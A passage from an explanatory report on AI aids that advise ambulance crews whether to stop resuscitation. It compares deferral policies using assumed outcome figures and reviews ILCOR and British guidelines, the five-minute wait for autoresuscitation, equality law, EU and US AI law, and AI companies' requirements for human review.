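Trials do not avoid the problem either. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing randomized trial to estimate what a newer model would have done for patients. The method works best when researchers eventually learn the correct answer for every patient, and it assumes that the prediction does not change that answer. Both conditions hold for a diagnosis such as pneumonia, which the patient has or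 doesn't have whatever the software predicts, but neither holds when a prediction of death leads a team to stop resuscitation.

Developers could still estimate the error rates of both the aid and the person it defers to in places where treatment continued regardless of the prediction, as it usually does in South Korea. Until they do, the aid's deferrals rest on a guess about which of the two is better.

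### Three policies on the same patients

Since nobody can calculate the best rule for deferral, a health service has to choose a general policy. It could let an aid recommend stopping once the aid's prediction is certain enough, limit the aid to recommending continuing or deferring, or have it only report evidence.

The three policies can be compared using the universal rule's results at 8% survival. Of 1,000 patients, 416 have a feature that calls for continuing, and all three policies treat them the same way. The policies differ over the other 584, ten of whom could survive. The outcome depends mostly on the person who decides, so the table includes both an attentive person and a rushed one.

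The behavior in the table is assumed. The attentive person, deciding alone, keeps treating eight of the ten possible survivors and half of the other 574 patients, for whom treatment is futile. Given a recommendation to stop, they keep treating only five of the ten and a fifth of the others, a drop roughly comparable to the one in experienced radiologists, whose accuracy was halved by wrong advice. Given the evidence without a recommendation, they still treat eight of the ten but only 30% of the others. The rushed person, deciding alone, stops treating four in five patients in both groups, and stops whenever they are given a recommendation to stop or a low percentage.

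| Policy for the 584 | Person deciding | Missed survivors | Patients who continue, of 1,000 | Total cost at a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend stopping | Attentive | 5 | 536 | 1,036 |
| Recommend stopping | Rushed | 10 | 416 | 1,416 |
| Defer | Attentive | 2 | 711 | 911 |
| Defer | Rushed | 8 | 533 | 1,333 |
| Report evidence | Attentive | 2 | 596 | 796 |
| Report evidence | Rushed | 10 | 416 | 1,416 |
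| Continue for everyone | Nobody | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The ranking depends on the threshold as well as the behavior. At 5%, recommending stopping to an attentive person has a loss of 636 and deferring has a loss of 751, because the extra futile attempts under deferring outweigh the three extra lives. If registry data hide some survivors among the 584, every policy that lets people stop is worse than it looks here.

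**Recommending stopping** works best when the aid is much more certain than the universal rule. An aid could recommend it only for patients in a coma who have at least two bad signs confirmed by a repeat test, a group in which researchers have found no good recoveries. People add little to these decisions and may do harm by prolonging treatment. Explicit advice would also help paramedics who have continued against their own judgment because they were unsure they were allowed to stop. Raffay and colleagues argue that some doctors may stop too early, and that a rule can help ensure every patient gets "a fair chance" first. In a service whose crews already stop too readily, an aid that recommended stopping only under strict conditions might save lives.

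The weakness is that the certainty level is an estimate from incomplete records. An aid trained on records from hospitals where doctors withdraw treatment early would reach 99% certainty too often, and the person checking it would probably have learned from the same hospitals.

An aid could recommend continuing treatment for promising patients and leave all other decisions to people. If it wrongly judges a patient promising, the result is some futile treatment, an error that can be corrected, unlike wrongly stopping. For the other patients, people decide as they would have without the aid. This makes it the easiest policy to introduce while the error rates are unknown.

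Deferring to a person is less neutral than it looks. Zhang and colleagues discuss deferral as a "neutral" prediction, after which a doctor acts as if there were no model, and they suggest checking this by comparing patients on whom two different models both defer. But a crew that has learned that the aid recommends continuing whenever it predicts some chance of survival may take a deferral to mean "stop." The deferral then acts as a recommendation to stop that has not met the required certainty level.

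Deferral also does harm if the person is a poor judge. *Doctors Are Inconsistent in Estimating Survival after CPR* reports that doctors also apply their estimates inconsistently when they decide on do-not-resuscitate orders. In the table, deferring to a rushed person loses eight lives, and continuing for everyone would be better. The same is true when nobody answers the phone. Treatment should therefore continue by default while the person decides, and after a time limit the aid should recommend continuing and check again. This adds some minutes of futile treatment, which the value of waiting can justify for a while but not indefinitely.

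The third policy, reporting the evidence to a person, works best when that person is attentive and knows something the aid does not, such as how frail the patient was or what they wanted. It also lets the people who have to live with the result set the threshold for stopping. One family can ask the crew to go on after hearing that about 17 in 1,000 similar patients survive, and another can choose to stop. But the figure is the same for all 584 patients, so on its own it cannot help anyone identify the ten who survived.

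More information does not always lead to better decisions. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, studied when software should show a person extra information, such as a model's prediction, before the person decides. They define its value for a case x as

VoI(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x),

where r₀ is the person's expected loss without the information and r₁ the loss with it. The value is negative when the information misleads people. They proved that the best policy is to show it only where the value is positive and, if there is a limit on how often the software may show it, where the value is highest. On benchmark data, selective showing beat both always showing the information and never showing it.

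They also ran two studies with people, each on a different task, comparing letting the software choose when to show a prediction with letting participants ask for it. The software's choices could improve results, but the advantage varied between tasks. One possible reason is that people follow advice less closely when they haven't asked for it. In resuscitation that may be a benefit, since a paramedic who hasn't asked for a bleak prediction may be less inclined to follow it.

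In live use, this method has the same limitation as the others, because it assumes that showing the information does not change the true answer. But researchers could use it with the early records of past patients whose outcomes are known. Some doctors would see the evidence and others would not. Comparing their errors would show how much the evidence helps, and which patients who recovered it would lead doctors to give up on.

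## Guidelines, laws and company policies on who decides

An ambulance service cannot choose among these policies just by which would lose the fewest lives. Clinical guidelines set out when crews may stop, laws limit who may decide and which facts they may use, and companies that supply AI models set conditions on how the models are used. Hardly any of these texts deal directly with AI advice to stop resuscitation, so a service must infer what they require from more general wording.

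### A conditional recommendation on very weak evidence

The International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation (ILCOR) reviews the evidence that regional councils use to write their guidelines. In ILCOR's draft recommendation of November 2024, Lauridsen and colleagues suggest that ambulance services "may implement" stopping rules for adults, but only after testing a rule on local patients and finding its specificity acceptable. They suggest not using the rules for children.

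The recommendation is conditional, so a service could reasonably decide either way. In the worksheet behind it, the task force rated the rules' accuracy as "very inaccurate," the lowest grade available. It rated both the benefits and the harms as large, and recorded that the balance between them varies. For the type of recommendation, it marked the middle of five options, which favors neither using a rule nor going without one. The published text, however, conditionally recommends using the rules.

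The task force also considered it inappropriate for a rule to miss 1% or more of survivors. None of the seven rules with pooled results meets that standard. The task force allowed the rules anyway because clinicians deciding alone vary widely and sometimes stop too early, and a rule might reduce both problems. It also noted that some services already use a rule, and that where crews take every patient to hospital, a rule could spare them dangerous journeys. These arguments are reasonable, but the evidence for them is thin. The Ontario trial was the only study of a rule in live use, and the task force lowered its certainty rating for that study from moderate to low.

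A rule for stopping resuscitation can look cost-effective and still recommend stopping for many patients who would survive, because so few patients survive overall. ILCOR cites a British analysis that rated a European Resuscitation Council rule among the most cost-effective, at £8,111 for each year of healthy life gained. When Smyth and colleagues applied 29 rules to English patients, that rule was one of the three that recommended stopping for about half of the survivors.

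The European and American guidelines of 2025 draw on the same reviews. The European Resuscitation Council's *ERC Guidelines 2025 Ethics in Resuscitation*, a consultation draft, relies on expert consensus where there was no evidence. The American guideline matches the stopping rule to the crew's level of training. According to *Resuscitation in Oncology*, a review for cancer specialists, the European and American bodies both accept stopping after roughly 20 to 30 minutes of advanced treatment, a looser limit than the European 20 minutes described earlier.

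For patients in a coma, the guidelines already described ask doctors to wait at least 72 hours and combine several tests, so that no decision rests on a single result. ILCOR's *2026 Evidence Update* (2026) reviews the evidence on those tests again, including brain-wave recordings, NSE and scans. Raffay and colleagues list AI among their topics in connection with resuscitation research, and a companion European guideline on how services are organized also covers it.

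### Britain's choice of judgment over a published rule

British researchers looked at much the same evidence as ILCOR and reached a different conclusion. In their project's final report, Smyth and colleagues conclude that none of the 29 rules they modelled would be suitable for the United Kingdom. Two of the researchers had declared their work on the British guideline as a conflict of interest in ILCOR's review, so the British group knew ILCOR's reasoning.

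Smyth and colleagues wrote a new guideline to help ambulance crews make decisions in the patient's best interests. It replaces one that had been in use for over 20 years without a formal evaluation. They developed it through several drafts and a conference where ambulance staff, professional bodies, palliative care groups and members of the public voted on what it should cover. Smyth and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians were the dominant group, so the guideline may lean toward their point of view.

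The new version took effect in April 2026, according to the publisher Class Professional. NWAS's *ToR and VoD*, a North West Ambulance Service summary for staff, gives the main provisions. Crews may stop treating an adult after 45 minutes without a sustained ROSC (here, a pulse lasting more than ten minutes). The clock starts when the first ambulance responder confirms the arrest. The previous limit was 30 minutes. Until October 2022 it was 20, according to AACE's *Termination and Verification of Death in Adults updated* (2022), a notice from the association of British ambulance services.

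Crews may stop sooner if they learn that treatment is futile or that the patient was frail. They should keep going, and leave for hospital quickly, when the patient is hypothermic or pregnant, has taken an overdose, has a penetrating injury, or may have a blood clot in the lungs. They should also take children to hospital. The guideline in theory allows crews to stop treating a child after 60 minutes, but NWAS advises against it.

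This is still partly a rule because it sets a time after which crews may stop, though they can continue for longer. It is also less cautious with some patients than the universal rule, which never recommends stopping after a shock or any ROSC. British crews may stop after 45 minutes despite a brief pulse, and the draft that Smyth and colleagues describe lets them stop in any heart rhythm.

A 45-minute limit seems cautious compared with the US hospital figures, in which the chance of survival fell below 1% after 39 minutes, but those patients collapsed in hospital. Smyth and colleagues describe how they developed the guideline but do not estimate how many patients would have survived with resuscitation beyond the limit. The provision for stopping early carries more risk, because a crew must judge futility and frailty within minutes, and the patient's death will seem to confirm their judgment.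 A service could check these cases by recording when and why the crew stopped.

### The five-minute wait

British crews record both the time they stop resuscitation and the time they verify death. Between those times, the heart monitor must show five minutes of continuous asystole. The patient must also be unresponsive, with no breathing or circulation.

The wait guards against autoresuscitation, the spontaneous return of circulation described earlier. Rzeźniczek, Gaczkowska and colleagues (2023), in *Lazarus Phenomenon or the Return from the Afterlife*, count 76 reported cases up to the end of 2022, ten of them in children. Nobody has established why it happens, but Gordon and colleagues list several plausible explanations. Rescuers who ventilate too forcefully can trap air in the chest, and the pressure keeps blood from returning to the heart until they stop. Drugs given during CPR may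 reach the heart late. The heart can also show no activity briefly after a shock, and a team that stops then may mistake the pause for death.

Five minutes of observation would miss some cases. Among the 63 patients in Gordon and colleagues' review, staff first noticed signs of life within five minutes in 30, after six to ten minutes in 14, and later or at an unrecorded time in 19, so the review recommends ten minutes. In some of the late cases, signs of life may have returned earlier but gone unnoticed because the team had left the patient and stopped watching the monitor.

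However, the British requirement is stricter than a five-minute timer because the asystole must be continuous. Of the 54 patients whose rhythm was recorded, 16 still had electrical activity when the team stopped, including four in ventricular fibrillation, all of whom survived. Under the British procedure, a crew could not verify death while that activity continued.

The five-minute wait protects only patients whose hearts restart unaided. A patient whom another ten minutes of compressions would have saved will show the same five minutes of asystole as one who could not be saved, so the wait cannot correct a wrong recommendation to stop.

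### Age and equality law

The British team ruled out the two older Japanese rules under the Equality Act 2010 because they use age, but the Act does not ban every use of age. *Age equality in UK healthcare policy and decision-making* explains that a service may treat people differently by age if doing so is a "proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim." The Act does not allow this defense for direct discrimination based on most other protected characteristics. A service that wanted to use age would have to argue that the improvement in accuracy justified it and that less discriminatory facts, such as frailty, could not replace it. That would be hard to show for a rule that recommends stopping treatment for a fit person of 69 and continuing it for a frail person of 67 in otherwise the same position.

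The Care Quality Commission and the British Medical Association have warned that using age in do-not-resuscitate decisions could be unlawful, according to *Navigating DNACPR decisions*, a study of how British hospital doctors make these decisions. Many doctors in the study still talked about age as a predictor. The paper also cites research on kidney patients in which the likelihood of having a do-not-resuscitate order rose by 16% with each ten years of age, after adjustment for other illnesses. *Age–Treatment Interactions in Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* reports the European Resuscitation Council's position that age alone should not determine how intensively crews treat a patient. In that paper's registry data, older people still benefited from early defibrillation.

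Removing age from a model would not end the legal risk, because the Act also covers indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral policy disadvantages older people. Frailty rises with age, so a model trained on frailty scores could give older patients much the same advice as one trained on age. A written rule makes its use of age visible, whereas a crew may stop resuscitation sooner on older patients without saying so, and the new British guideline does not rule that out.

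### Human oversight in AI law

European and American lawmakers have regulated AI in medicine but have not written specific rules for decisions to stop resuscitation. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and "decide, in any particular situation, not to use" it. The organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

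An AI tool that advised crews to stop CPR would very probably count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, because EU medical device law puts software in its strictest class if the decisions it informs could cause death. But the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, hospitals in the EU must rely mainly on medical device law and their own procedures.

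If a system identifies someone from a camera image, the Act in most cases requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 14 contains no such requirement for a recommendation to end life-saving treatment.

US law gives more weight to how much time clinicians have. Under a 2016 statute, software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, they can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations and need not rely mainly on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on this exemption, reissued in January 2026, excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions because clinicians are unlikely to have time for such a review. Software that analyzes a heart tracing is also excluded. The FDA would therefore regulate a stopping aid for ambulance crews as a device, but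 this does not prohibit its use.

State laws mostly address other situations. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI deny care as medically unnecessary and reserves that decision for a licensed professional. The act governs payment, so it would not cover a paramedic who follows an AI aid's advice. Texas allows practitioners to use AI recommendations on diagnosis and treatment if they review the records that the AI creates. Texas providers must also tell patients when they use AI in care, but in an emergency they need only do so as soon as reasonably possible, so a family might learn of the aid's role in the decision only after the patient had died.

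### What AI companies require

General-purpose models have contract terms covering medical use. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit automating high-stakes medical decisions "without human review" and giving tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review medical advice or decisions before they are final. This applies to products that serve consumers directly, so it may not cover a tool that a hospital buys for its own staff.

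Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses bars automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in areas such as healthcare "without human supervision." The 2025 terms for developers who build on its Gemini models went further and ruled out use in clinical practice. A start-up that used that service to build a tool for advising when to stop resuscitation would have breached its contract even if doctors reviewed the tool's output.

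These policies bind customers but give patients no right to a review. A company that discovers a breach can do little more than cut off the customer's access.

### Whether "a human decides" is defined well enough

An older British policy, written without AI in mind, defines the human decision more precisely than any of the texts about AI. Before the 2026 guideline, NWAS's *Priority 4* covered patients whose hearts had electrical activity but no pulse.

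| Text | Who decides | If that person is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| NWAS policy | An advanced paramedic, consultant paramedic or doctor, at the scene or remotely | The crew takes the patient to hospital with CPR under way |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A person with the competence, training and authority to oversee the system | Not specified |
| FDA guidance | A health professional, who may lack time to review the advice | Not specified |
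| OpenAI and Google policies | A human reviewer or supervisor | Not specified |
| Anthropic policy | A qualified professional in the field | Not specified |

The last column matters most when there is little time, because it shows what a crew does while it waits for an answer. The ambulance policy required crews to continue treatment, although doing so at the scene would usually be safer than making the journey the policy required.

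The AI texts also do not specify what the person has to do. A paramedic who glances at a screen showing "stop" and taps to confirm has arguably reviewed the recommendation. The experiments on automation bias suggest that such a review would let many errors through. To strengthen it, a service could require the paramedic to record a decision before seeing the aid's advice, and require a second person to agree whenever the advice is to stop. Neither step needs new legislation, and the crew would continue compressions while waiting for the second person.

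The company policies also do not distinguish between wrongly stopping resuscitation and wrongly continuing it. Requiring human review before an aid can advise a crew to continue would protect almost nobody, and the delay could use up the minutes that the warning was meant to save for a patient about to lose treatment. The case for requiring a human decision is much stronger when the advice is to stop.
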